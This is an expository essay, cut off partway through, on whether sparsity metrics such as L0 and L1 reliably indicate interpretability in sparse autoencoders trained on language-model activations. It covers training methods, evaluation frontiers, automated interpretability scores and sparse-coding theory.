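# Is Sparsity a Valid Proxy for Interpretability in Sparse Autoencoders Trained on Language Models?

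## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how is sparsity used to train and choose one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model to break those activations into parts a person can understand. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a long vector of numbers, or activations, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, the vector has 4,096 entries. The model computes its next word from these vectors, so whatever it represents about the text must be in them, but a person can't tell what that is by looking at the raw numbers.

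A single neuron, which is one entry of the vector, is a poor unit for explaining a model. As Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues note in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to a range of seemingly unrelated concepts. A list of the neurons active on a sentence therefore explains very little. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. If so, the units worth finding are directions in activation space, and there are more of them than the vector has entries.

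An SAE searches for such directions by approximating each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned list, called its dictionary. Each direction belongs to a latent, which is one hidden unit of the SAE, and the number of latents is the SAE's width. A feature is a concept or direction that the language model itself represents. Many papers use "feature" for both, which obscures the disputed question of whether a latent matches anything the model represents.

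Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both applied SAEs to language models in 2023. From the start, the method rested on an assumption that *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) later stated as "to be interpretable the decomposition must be sparse". Sparse here means that few latents are active at once. Interpretability is slow and expensive to measure, while counting active latents takes minutes, so researchers have relied on the count both to train SAEs and to decide which is best.

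### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix E, adds a bias b, and replaces every negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

The result z is the code, with one entry per latent. The decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the original vector:

x̂ = Dz + c

The columns of the matrix D are the dictionary directions, and c is a constant offset. The code is usually many times longer than x, but nearly all of its entries are zero.

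In a small example, the activation is x = (3.1, 3.9), and three latents have decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, with biases of −3, −4 and 0, and the offset is zero. The dot products of x with the three directions are 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98. Adding the biases gives 0.1, −0.1 and 4.98, and ReLU sets the negative number to zero, so the code is z = (0.1, 0, 4.98). The decoder then computes 0.1 × (1, 0) + 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.088, 3.984), which is close to x, with a squared error of about 0.007.

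L0 and L1 both measure how sparse this code is. L0 is the number of non-zero entries, here 2, and L1 is the sum of their absolute values, here 5.08. Researchers report the L0 of a whole SAE as an average over many tokens. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE, so "high sparsity" in a paper means a low L0.

The original training method minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, and its coefficient λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy to trade for a smaller code. In the worked example, setting the first latent to zero from its activation of 0.1 would raise the error from 0.007 to 0.020 and lower the L1 from 5.08 to 4.98. With λ = 0.2, the total loss drops from 1.023 to 1.016, so training favours setting the latent to zero. With λ = 0.05, the total rises from 0.261 to 0.269, so training favours keeping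 it. The loss doesn't measure meaning, so if the remaining latents turn out to be understandable, that has to come from some connection between sparse codes and meaningful ones.

### The L1 penalty and its two defects

Researchers want few active latents, meaning a low L0, but L0 is a count. A tiny change to a weight almost never changes it, so the gradient that training follows is zero nearly everywhere. They can penalise L1 instead because it falls smoothly as an activation falls and, for a single latent, reaches zero exactly when L0 does. However, L1 can also fall without fewer latents being active. Halving every latent's value and doubling every decoder direction halves L1 but leaves the reconstruction and L0 unchanged. The usual way to prevent this is to hold each decoder direction at length one.

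The first defect of L1 is shrinkage, the pulling of activations below their true values. Suppose a latent should have the value x = 1, and training chooses its value h to minimise (x − h)² + λ|h|. Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(x − h) + λ = 0, so h = x − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, h is 0.9. With λ = 1, the case that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues draw, h is 0.5, even though a perfect reconstruction was available. Activations above λ/2 all shrink by that amount, so strong ones lose a smaller share of their value, and activations below λ/2 become zero. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) derives a similar result for a loss that also depends on the model's dimension d. If the L1 coefficient is c, a feature of true strength g comes out at g − cd/2, and features weaker than cd/2 vanish. Rescaling the activations afterwards may not repair the damage, because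 an SAE trained with this penalty may also have learned worse directions.

The second defect is that L1 can rank codes in the opposite order to L0. The code (3, 0, 0, 0) has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 3, while the code (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has an L0 of 4 and an L1 of 2. These two codes could not represent the same activation if the decoder directions have length one, since four steps of 0.5 cannot cover a distance of 3. But the reversal can also happen for a single activation. Take the vector (1.2, 0, 0). Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) rebuild it exactly with values of 1 each, for an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 2. Three latents whose directions lie closer to the vector, each with a component of 0.96 along it and sideways components that cancel, also rebuild it exactly, with values of about 0.42 each. Their L0 is 3 and their L1 is 1.25, so training with an L1 penalty would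 favor the denser code.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues attributed shrinkage to the encoder having two tasks, detecting which latents are active and estimating how strongly. Their Gated SAE computes the two separately and applies the L1 penalty only to detection. They reported that this solved shrinkage in typical settings and that the Gated SAE needed about half as many active latents as a standard SAE for comparable reconstruction. Most later designs drop the L1 penalty altogether.

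### TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

The simplest alternative is to fix the number of active latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) uses a TopK encoder, which computes a value for every latent, keeps the k largest, and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone. In the worked example, with k = 1, TopK keeps the 4.98 and discards the 0.1. No penalty shrinks the surviving value, and the experimenter sets L0 directly instead of tuning λ by trial and error. Gao and colleagues also argue that TopK makes latents more monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one concept, because it removes small stray activations.

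TopK has two drawbacks. The first is that very wide SAEs tend to accumulate dead latents, which stop firing at some point in training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents by initializing the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss that gets dead latents firing again. The second drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, regardless of how much there is to describe.

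Bussmann, Leask and Nanda relaxed that rule in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Their method pools the latent values of a whole batch of n tokens and keeps the n × k largest. Suppose k is 2 and a batch holds two tokens, one with latent values 5.0, 0.1, 0 and 0, the other with 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 and 0.6. TopK keeps two values for each token, including the negligible 0.1. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are 5.0, 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0, so the first token gets one latent and the second gets three, still an average of two. In a trained SAE, the number of latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch rule with a fixed cut-off so that a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in its batch. They estimate the cut-off by taking the smallest value kept in each of a number of batches and averaging them.

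JumpReLU learns a separate threshold θ for each latent. The encoder outputs zero if the latent's value is below θ and passes the value through unchanged if it is above. With a threshold of 0.5, the worked case again loses the 0.1 and keeps the full 4.98. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues trained these thresholds with a penalty on L0 itself. L0 still has no usable gradient on any one input, but the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly as a threshold moves, because some inputs always have values just above or just below it. So they used a straight-through estimator, which estimates the slope of the average loss from inputs whose values fall within a very narrow window around the threshold. Setting the latent to zero on those inputs lowers the penalty by λ but increases reconstruction error. If the penalty falls by more than the error rises, on average, training raises the threshold.

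An experimenter who trains a JumpReLU SAE this way can't set L0 directly and has to find a suitable λ by repeated runs. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google avoided this search in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a public suite of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, by replacing the plain penalty with λ(2/L*)(L0 − L*)², which grows with the squared distance from a target count L*. This penalty increases when too few latents fire as well as when too many do.

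All these methods control mean L0, which is the sum of the latents' firing rates and doesn't show how evenly the firing is distributed. In an SAE with 131,000 latents and an L0 of 50, latents fire on about one token in 2,600 on average, but a handful could fire constantly. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and that these latents tend to be harder to interpret. They make up less than 0.06% of latents at that width, but 70 of them would contribute at least 7 to L0. A penalty on L0 alone had not eliminated such latents, but McDougall and colleagues did so by adding a separate penalty against them.

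### The sparsity–reconstruction frontier

For a given method and width, allowing fewer latents to fire makes reconstruction worse. A single SAE is therefore little evidence about a method. Researchers instead train a series of SAEs at the same width with different values of λ or k, and plot reconstruction quality against L0. The best points form the sparsity–reconstruction frontier. If one method's curve lies above another's throughout, the first method reconstructs better at every sparsity level, which researchers call a Pareto improvement.

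Researchers measure reconstruction quality directly by the squared error, normally divided by the error of always predicting the average activation. They also measure it indirectly, by splicing the SAE's output into the running language model in place of the true activation and seeing how much worse the model predicts the next token. They often rescale this second result into "loss recovered", where 100% means the SAE adds no loss and 0% means it adds as much as replacing the activation with zeros. If a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the SAE spliced in and 10.0 with zeros, the loss recovered is 1 − 0.2/7.0, or about 97%.

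That scale makes SAEs look better than they are, because replacing activations with zeros damages the model so badly that almost any other replacement does better. Gao and colleagues reported 98.2% for their 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4. They also measured the damage in terms of training compute, and found that GPT-4 with the same SAE spliced in had the loss of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

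Which method performs best can depend on the measure. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues compared SAEs on three layers of Gemma 2 9B and found that JumpReLU reconstructed at least as well as TopK, and often slightly better, at the same L0. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small in both squared error and harm to the model's predictions. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower squared error at every setting they tried, but it harmed the model's predictions less only at k = 16. They also pointed out that earlier studies had compared JumpReLU SAEs with others that had noticeably different L0, because nobody could set a JumpReLU SAE's L0 exactly.

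The papers that introduced Gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders based their claims of progress on the frontier between sparsity and reconstruction. They either checked that interpretability had not got worse or assumed it had not. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues ran a small double-blind study with expert raters and concluded that Gated latents were about as interpretable as the older kind, but could not settle which was better. The JumpReLU paper used both human and automated ratings and found the methods similar. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability. They reasoned that BatchTopK is so close to TopK in design that its latents should be about as interpretable.

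Researchers who use the frontier acknowledge its limits. Gao and colleagues state that improving it is not the end goal. An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token, they note, could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, the best score on both axes, but explain nothing. They also consider it unfair to compare errors between SAEs of different widths, since a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which presents a suite of eight tests for SAEs, repeats the extreme case and calls the frontier "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluation. It may not even be necessary, since on synthetic data with known answers the frontier can rank a correct dictionary below a wrong one.

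### The L0 values in use

Karvonen and colleagues say L0 usually ranges from 20 to 200, and attribute this range to earlier work that found the most interpretable latents there. The range still leaves a wide choice, since a reader would have 20 latents to consider for each token at the low end and 200 at the high end.

Google's current suite covers most of this range and lets the user choose. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs with target L0 values of 10 and 100 for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, and SAEs with targets of 10, 50 and 150 for four layers of each model. The model card for *gemma scope 2 4b it* sorts the SAEs into small (10–20), medium (30–60) and large (60–150), while *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* starts the top band at 90. When McDougall and colleagues compared SAEs for the 1B model, a higher L0 improved reconstruction without a significant effect on automated interpretability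 scores. They add that the field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, released 14 groups of TopK SAEs for seven of its models, with k set to 50 or 100. When describing the training, the team explains the extra-wide SAEs for some models as a way to capture finer-grained structure, but gives no reason for the two values of k. In the mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of their network for each token, the narrower SAEs have k = 50 and the wider ones k = 100, so comparing them changes both width and sparsity.

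Researchers who train SAEs for a single study tend to reuse an existing sparsity setting. The SAE for GPT-4o in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) has k = 64, as do the BatchTopK SAEs in *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), which follow a public training recipe. The SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) have an L0 of about 64 across several models and layers under that study's default settings. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) uses k = 192 for two Qwen3 models of very different sizes, and states that its sparsity settings were the software library's defaults, with no tuning for the model. Defaults are reasonable when the SAE is a minor tool in a larger study, but their use makes the recurrence of 64 weak evidence that 64 suits any of these models.

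Researchers can also match L0 across SAEs and then use reconstruction to choose among them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares several kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B. It sets the target L0 of the JumpReLU SAEs to match the k of the others. Its main experiments use the SAEs that explain more than 85% of the variance in unseen activations. It also includes two other methods for comparison, which explain only about 62% and 55%.

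### How an automated interpretability score works

To test whether sparsity tracks interpretability, we need a measure of interpretability that is not based on counting latents. The most common such measure uses a language model as the judge. Karvonen and colleagues describe their procedure in enough detail to follow.

For each latent, Karvonen and colleagues collect text sequences on which it fires, some with the highest values and others drawn with probability proportional to the latent's value. They mark the tokens where it fires and ask a language model to write a short description of what the latent responds to. They then test the description on 14 other sequences: ten chosen at random, two on which the latent fires most strongly, and two from across its range. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, is given the description and the 14 sequences, shuffled and unmarked, and predicts which of them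 activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents per SAE, excluding dead ones. McDougall and colleagues use a similar classification test.

If none of the ten random sequences in the test activates the latent, a judge that answers "no" every time still gets 10 out of 14, or 0.71. Useful scores therefore lie between roughly 0.7 and 1, and SAEs often differ by only a few hundredths. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores for BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen3-8B. Two SAEs trained on small random samples of data scored 0.852 at an L0 of 86 and 0.854 at an L0 of 170. Two others, trained on equally small samples chosen by a different rule, scored 0.878 at an L0 of 63 and 0.840 at an L0 of 128. Roughly doubling the number of active latents barely changed the score in the first pair and lowered it by about 0.04 in the second.

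A description can score well by being only roughly right. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation covering every instance of "stop" did well on an earlier version of the score, in which a model predicted how strongly the latent fires on each token. That explanation has high recall because it covers every case where the latent fires, but it also covers many where the latent doesn't. A classification test with ten random sequences has much the same weakness, because few random sequences contain the word "stop", so the loose explanation rarely leads the judge to a wrong answer. The more specific a latent is, the less such a test can distinguish an exact description from a loose one. Gao and colleagues expected this problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their latents become rarer and more specific.

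A high score shows that someone can write a short description that predicts fairly well where a latent fires. It doesn't show whether the language model uses that latent's direction for anything. For this reason, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates four outcomes: whether the SAE recovers the structure it was meant to find, whether descriptions of its latents make discriminating predictions, whether an explanation identifies computation the model performs, and whether the SAE helps with a task. Success on one does not imply success on another. Interpretability in the narrow sense is the second outcome, but people who hope to learn from SAEs how a model works usually want the first and third as well.

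### What a valid proxy would have to do

The claim that sparsity is a proxy for interpretability means different things depending on what the researcher uses sparsity for, and each version needs its own evidence.

As a training target, sparsity shapes the dictionary. The claim is that, among all the dictionaries that reconstruct the activations well, the ones with sparse codes are the ones whose directions correspond to real concepts. For this to work, sparsity has to steer training towards a meaningful dictionary rather than a meaningless one that reconstructs equally well, but a still sparser SAE need not be better. The claim fails if an SAE can lower its loss by replacing a meaningful latent with a less meaningful one, because training will then make the replacement. The newer methods use sparsity in a weaker way than the L1 penalty did, as a constraint whose level a person has chosen.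 A TopK loss contains no reward for using fewer than k latents, and McDougall and colleagues' squared penalty increases when an SAE falls below its target.

That level is the tuning setting, where the researcher holds the method, width and data fixed and decides whether 20, 50 or 200 latents should fire. Many people assume that a lower L0 gives more interpretable latents but worse reconstruction. For this rule to be valid, interpretability would have to rise steadily as L0 falls. L0 would also be a useful guide if interpretability peaked at some value that researchers could locate for a given model and layer. It would be no guide in either sense if it had no effect on interpretability, or if different measures of interpretability peaked at different values. In the Gemma 3 1B SAEs, L0 had no significant effect on the automated score, which counts against the simple rule that lower is better,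 at least for that score.

A low L0 directly reduces the work of accounting for an activation, because L0 is the number of active latents a person has to read. Over a passage of 100 tokens, an SAE with an L0 of 50 gives 5,000 latent activations to look through, and one with an L0 of 200 gives 20,000. The shorter list is easier to read whether or not the individual latents are interpretable. Arguments for sparsity sometimes move from this fact to the separate claim that the individual latents are clearer.

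Sparsity's most demanding role is as a selection criterion. A researcher compares finished SAEs that may differ in method, width and training data, and picks the one with the lowest L0 at a given reconstruction quality, or the best reconstruction at a given L0. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* includes an evaluation table that marks L0 with a downward arrow, the usual sign that lower is better, beside columns for reconstruction and interpretability. For this to work, the ranking by sparsity and reconstruction would have to agree with the ranking by interpretability across SAEs that differ in many ways at once. A relationship found by varying k within a single method doesn't guarantee that. The rankings would also have to keep agreeing when researchers optimize for sparsity and reconstruction. For several years, researchers have designed new kinds of SAE specifically to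 improve the tradeoff between the two, and a design can do so by activating fewer latents even if this makes the latents harder to understand.

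## Why would a sparse code be expected to be interpretable?

Researchers have two separate reasons to expect a sparse code to be interpretable. The first is that if a language model builds each activation by adding up a few features from a large set, the sparsest way to write that activation should reveal which features the model used. The second is that a person can follow a description with 20 parts more easily than one with 4,000. We can learn something about the model from the first argument, if its premises hold, but the second concerns only the length of the description.

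### From natural images to superposition

The discovery argument comes from research on vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used an algorithm to find a set of small image components that could rebuild photographs of natural scenes, using as few components as possible for each patch. They did not specify the components in advance. The algorithm found short edges and bars, each at a particular place, angle and scale, much like the patterns that make cells in the primary visual cortex fire. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined the case that matters for SAEs, where there are more components than dimensions. The components then overlap, so the same image can be described in many ways, and sparsity selects a description that uses only the components needed to represent the image.

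Olshausen and Field could compare their result with what physiologists already knew about the visual cortex. Nobody has an independent list of a language model's features, so applying the method to language models requires an argument that such features exist and are sparse.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed that many features are rare. Most tokens, for example, don't refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a clause describing music. They then trained small networks to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.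 *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) later reproduced the simplest case, in which two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

The pentagon shows why this packing works and when it fails. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the dot products of the activation with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative results to zero leaves only the first feature. But if the first and third features are both active at strength 1, their sum has length 0.62 and points along the second feature's direction. No decoder can distinguish this activation from one in which only the second feature is active, at strength 0.62, so the sparsest code wrongly picks the second feature. Thousands of dimensions provide far more room, because the number of nearly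 perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, but the argument still holds only if few enough features are active at once.

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition happens in toy networks, but said it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons in real models are weaker evidence of superposition than they seem. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that even without superposition, neurons respond to several features when the feature directions are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with individual neurons.

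### How sparsity picks out one dictionary

Suppose a model has two features, exactly one of which is active at a time, always at strength 1. Every activation is then either (1, 0) or (0, 1). A dictionary with those two directions can reconstruct each activation with one latent, so its L0 and L1 are both 1.

Rotating the dictionary by 45 degrees gives the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The activation (1, 0) is now 0.71 times the first direction minus 0.71 times the second, and (0, 1) is 0.71 times the first plus 0.71 times the second. Reconstruction is still perfect, but L0 has risen from 1 to 2 and L1 from 1 to about 1.41. (An SAE with a ReLU can't produce negative values, so it would need an extra latent pointing the opposite way to the second direction. The L0 and L1 would be the same.) A loss with only a reconstruction term would be the same for both dictionaries. But the first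 rotated latent fires equally on both features, so its activation doesn't show which one is present.

The example also shows why L1 is useful in training despite its defects. L0 is 2 at every rotation from 5 to 85 degrees. But L1 is 1.08 at 5 degrees and falls steadily to 1 as the rotation shrinks, so training that lowers L1 will turn the dictionary back towards the true features.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) also argues, in general terms, that a dense code can be rotated without harming reconstruction and that sparsity removes most of that freedom. How much it removes depends on the data. If the activations were spread evenly around a circle, every rotation would give the same average L1. If the two features were active together in a share q of cases, giving the activation (1, 1), the true dictionary would have an average L0 of 1 + q and the rotated one 2 − q. The rotated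 dictionary would therefore be sparser whenever q exceeded one half. Zhao notes that no method that learns only from reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

### When the sparsest code is the right one

Mathematicians had worked out conditions for a sparse code to be unique well before anyone trained an SAE. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling*, present the standard result, the Donoho–Elad condition, which depends on the dictionary's spark. The spark is the smallest number of dictionary directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that they sum to zero under some set of non-zero weights. If a code reproduces an activation exactly and has fewer than spark/2 non-zero entries, every other exact code for that activation has more non-zero entries.

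To prove this, suppose two different codes give the same activation. Subtracting one from the other gives a set of weights under which the directions cancel, so the difference has at least as many non-zero entries as the spark. The two codes together must have at least that many, so if one has fewer than half the spark, the other has more than half. In the pentagon, no two directions are linearly dependent, but any three are because they lie in a plane. The spark is therefore 3, and the condition covers codes with one active latent but not the case with two active features.

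A random dictionary in n dimensions has a spark of n + 1. For the 4,096-entry vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, codes with up to 2,048 active latents would therefore be unique, and SAEs use far fewer. But the spark of a learned dictionary is impractical to compute, and a unique code can still be hard to find. Bruckstein and colleagues also give a stricter condition based on coherence, μ, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. If a code has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) non-zero entries, it is the sparsest, and both minimizing L1 and a simple greedy search will find it.

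This stricter guarantee is weak at typical SAE sizes. With 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, μ can't be lower than about 0.015, so the guarantee covers at most 33 active latents, while published SAEs typically use 20 to 200. A single pair of latents with a cosine of 0.5 would reduce it to one active latent. This is a worst-case result, though, and typical cases are better. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies a single ReLU layer, much like an SAE's encoder, reading features that are either on or off. It proves that, for well-spread directions, the layer can identify every combination of active features up to a number on the order of √d, where d is the dimension. For random combinations, the layer succeeds with high probability up to the order of d/log n, where n is the number of features.

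All these results assume that the dictionary is known, but an SAE has to learn its dictionary. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proved that enough data can also determine an unknown dictionary, up to the order and scale of its directions. The theorem requires a dictionary that meets the spark condition, noiseless data and codes with at most k non-zero entries. One version also requires k + 1 random examples of every possible combination of k features, which is about 650,000 examples for 100 features and k = 3, and about 10⁶⁷ for 16,384 features and k = 20. Fewer examples may be enough, but the text used to train an SAE will never contain most combinations.

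*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses an example to show why combinations matter. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree standing alone, they would have to invent a second word, "nosidewalk", and use both words instead of just "tree". Peng and colleagues proved a general version. If at most K features are ever active at once, and every combination of K features occurs with enough variety in their strengths, then any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must use at least 2K directions for some activations.

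Noise is another gap between the theorems and practice, since even Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE reconstructed GPT-4's activations imperfectly. The part an SAE leaves out may include noise, features it missed, and structure that isn't a sparse sum.

An SAE's encoder computes its code in a single pass rather than searching for the sparsest one. That search is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Suppose two latents have directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (1, 0). A greedy search picks the first latent, subtracts its contribution, finds nothing left and stops. An encoder that uses the same directions computes 1 for the first latent and 0.8 for the second. To keep the second at zero, it needs a bias of −0.8, which also keeps that latent at zero whenever its own feature is present at a strength below 0.8. Training can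 cancel this overlap by giving the encoder different directions from the decoder, but it can't cancel every overlap when there are more latents than dimensions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that such near-linear encoders are probably not expressive enough to reach the solutions that the theorems describe. It adds that researchers know little about whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet the theorems' conditions.

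Theoretical work on SAEs often also assumes that features occur independently of one another. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, gives every feature the same chance of being active whatever else is present. Real text violates this assumption, since a passage that mentions a goalkeeper is much more likely than others to mention a penalty. The theorems give sufficient conditions for recovering features, so SAEs may still recover them when those conditions don't hold. But the theorems then can't guarantee that any particular SAE does so, and researchers have to test it by experiment.

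### A short explanation can be meaningless

The reading argument doesn't depend on this mathematics. Elhage and colleagues write that if a representation splits into features that can be understood separately, people can reason about a model "without fitting the whole thing in our heads". This requires each feature to be understandable without the others, but L0 measures only how many features are active.

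A finite version of Gao and colleagues' infinitely wide SAE shows the difference. Suppose there are 20 features, each on or off independently and with equal probability, which gives 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations. A dictionary with one latent per feature has 20 latents and an average L0 of 10. A dictionary with one latent per combination has about a million latents and an L0 of 1. Both reconstruct perfectly, so a comparison based on sparsity and reconstruction would favor the larger dictionary. Each of its latents fires on exactly one kind of input, so a description of it could be short and accurate. But the larger dictionary is only a lookup table, and it doesn't reveal that there are 20 features or that two inputs share 19 of them. Adding a twenty-first feature would require one more latent in the smaller dictionary and about a million more in the larger one.

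Peng and colleagues' theorem implies that no exact dictionary can have a lower maximum L0 than the true one, which seems to rule out such tables. The theorem assumes that features vary continuously in strength, so there are infinitely many distinct activations and no finite table can list them all exactly. A real SAE only has to be approximately right, so a finite table could be accurate enough. In practice the limit on width prevents this, since an SAE with 16,384 latents has to reuse them across billions of tokens. Sparsity is therefore informative only when the size of the dictionary is also limited, which is one reason some researchers prefer to measure total description length, including the dictionary.

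The same gap appears in less extreme cases. According to Zhao, a useful explanation should be faithful to what the model computes, simple enough for a person to inspect, and broad enough to hold on new examples. Zhao notes that a dictionary can be sparse and have appealing labels without contributing to the behavior it's supposed to explain.

### Variables that are active together

Another objection is that the most useful variables for thinking about a subject are often not sparse. Temperature, humidity and wind speed describe the weather well because each can vary independently of the others. All three have a value every day, so a code that uses them has an L0 of 3 on every input about weather. An SAE with enough latents could lower that to 1 by using separate latents for muggy evenings, cold dry gales and so on. Each of these latents would be easy to name. But if the model's later layers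 work with temperature, humidity and wind speed, the latents describe common results of the computation rather than the quantities it uses. The model could also handle a hot, dry gale even if none appeared in its training data, but the dictionary would have no latent for it.

If this is right, sparsity can make a dictionary both easier to label and less like the model. The usual reply is that language models deal with a huge range of subjects but only a few at once. Temperature may matter throughout a weather report, but it is irrelevant to Latin grammar or computer code, so it is rare across all text. The SAE also has a limited number of latents. If 16,384 latents have to cover 1,000 subjects, each subject gets about 16, which is plenty for three weather variables but far too few for every kind of weather.

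The reply is reasonable, but it again depends on the width. At 16 million latents, the same 1,000 subjects would have 16,000 each, and splitting the weather into hundreds of types would use only a small share of them. The reply also doesn't help with variables that matter almost everywhere, such as the language of a text or how formal it is. To represent these, a faithful dictionary might need latents that fire on a large share of tokens. McDougall and colleagues' penalty on frequently firing latents would discourage them. Such latents tend to be hard to interpret, but that doesn't show that they are wrong.

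### Are language model activations sparse sums?

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tried to test the premise directly. They alternately fitted a dictionary and a sparse code, with an L1 penalty, rather than training an SAE. They then compared the code's sparsity with that of codes for data of known structure.

They first needed a measure that could detect sparsity. They built artificial activations in 256 dimensions by summing random directions from a set of 1,024 and adding noise, then compared four measures. The most reliable was the final loss divided by the penalty coefficient and by the average size of the largest entry in each code. If reconstruction is perfect and all active features are equally strong, this equals the number of active features. It followed the true number of active features closely up to about 20 and then levelled off.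 It also distinguished sparse data from Gaussian noise, noise with a few extremely large vectors, and vectors whose entries are random signs.

L0, the count of non-zero entries, did worse. It overestimated the number of active features in the sparse data and couldn't reliably distinguish that data from the noise with extreme values. This is awkward for a field that relies on L0, although Deng and colleagues used a different fitting method from an SAE's, and L0 might do better with a modern method.

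They then tested token embeddings, the vectors a language model looks up before any computation. For several BERT, TinyStories and GPT models, the measure was much lower than for Gaussian noise, and the code explained over 90% of the variance. In four small BERT models, every layer appeared sparse, with the first and last layers the sparsest. The components were sometimes meaningful too. GPT-2's embedding of "season" had three main components, whose top tokens concerned broadcast shows, the seasons of the year and lengths of time, while the tokens closest to the full embedding mixed sport, television and weather.

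This is evidence for sparse structure, but it covers little of what SAEs are used for. A token's embedding is the same in every context, and the only deeper layers tested were in BERT models much smaller than today's language models. The Gaussian data used for comparison also had equal variance in every direction, whereas real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. That difference could account for part of the gap even without discrete features. A low score also doesn't rule out the weather objection, since a dictionary of weather types would look sparse too.

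More recently, Peng and colleagues tested a different prediction. If activations are sparse sums of fixed features, then SAEs of different sizes, or trained on different text, should find many of the same features. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Pairs of SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their latents. With principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance without requiring sparsity, the overlap was mostly 0% and never more than 15%.

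This large difference suggests that sparse dictionaries are capturing something stable. That may not be a set of features the model uses, because SAEs could also agree if they all picked up the same regularities in text. Peng and colleagues tested embedding models rather than models that generate text, and they acknowledge earlier findings that SAEs differing only in their random starting point learn different latents. Their theory also requires an appropriate level of sparsity, though they report some flexibility, so it doesn't support the idea that a lower L0 is always better.

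### Features that are not single directions

An SAE assumes that each feature is a single direction and can vary only in strength along it. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes this as the usual case but cites Engels and colleagues (2024) for more complex structures. The best-known example is the days of the week, which lie roughly on a circle within a plane.

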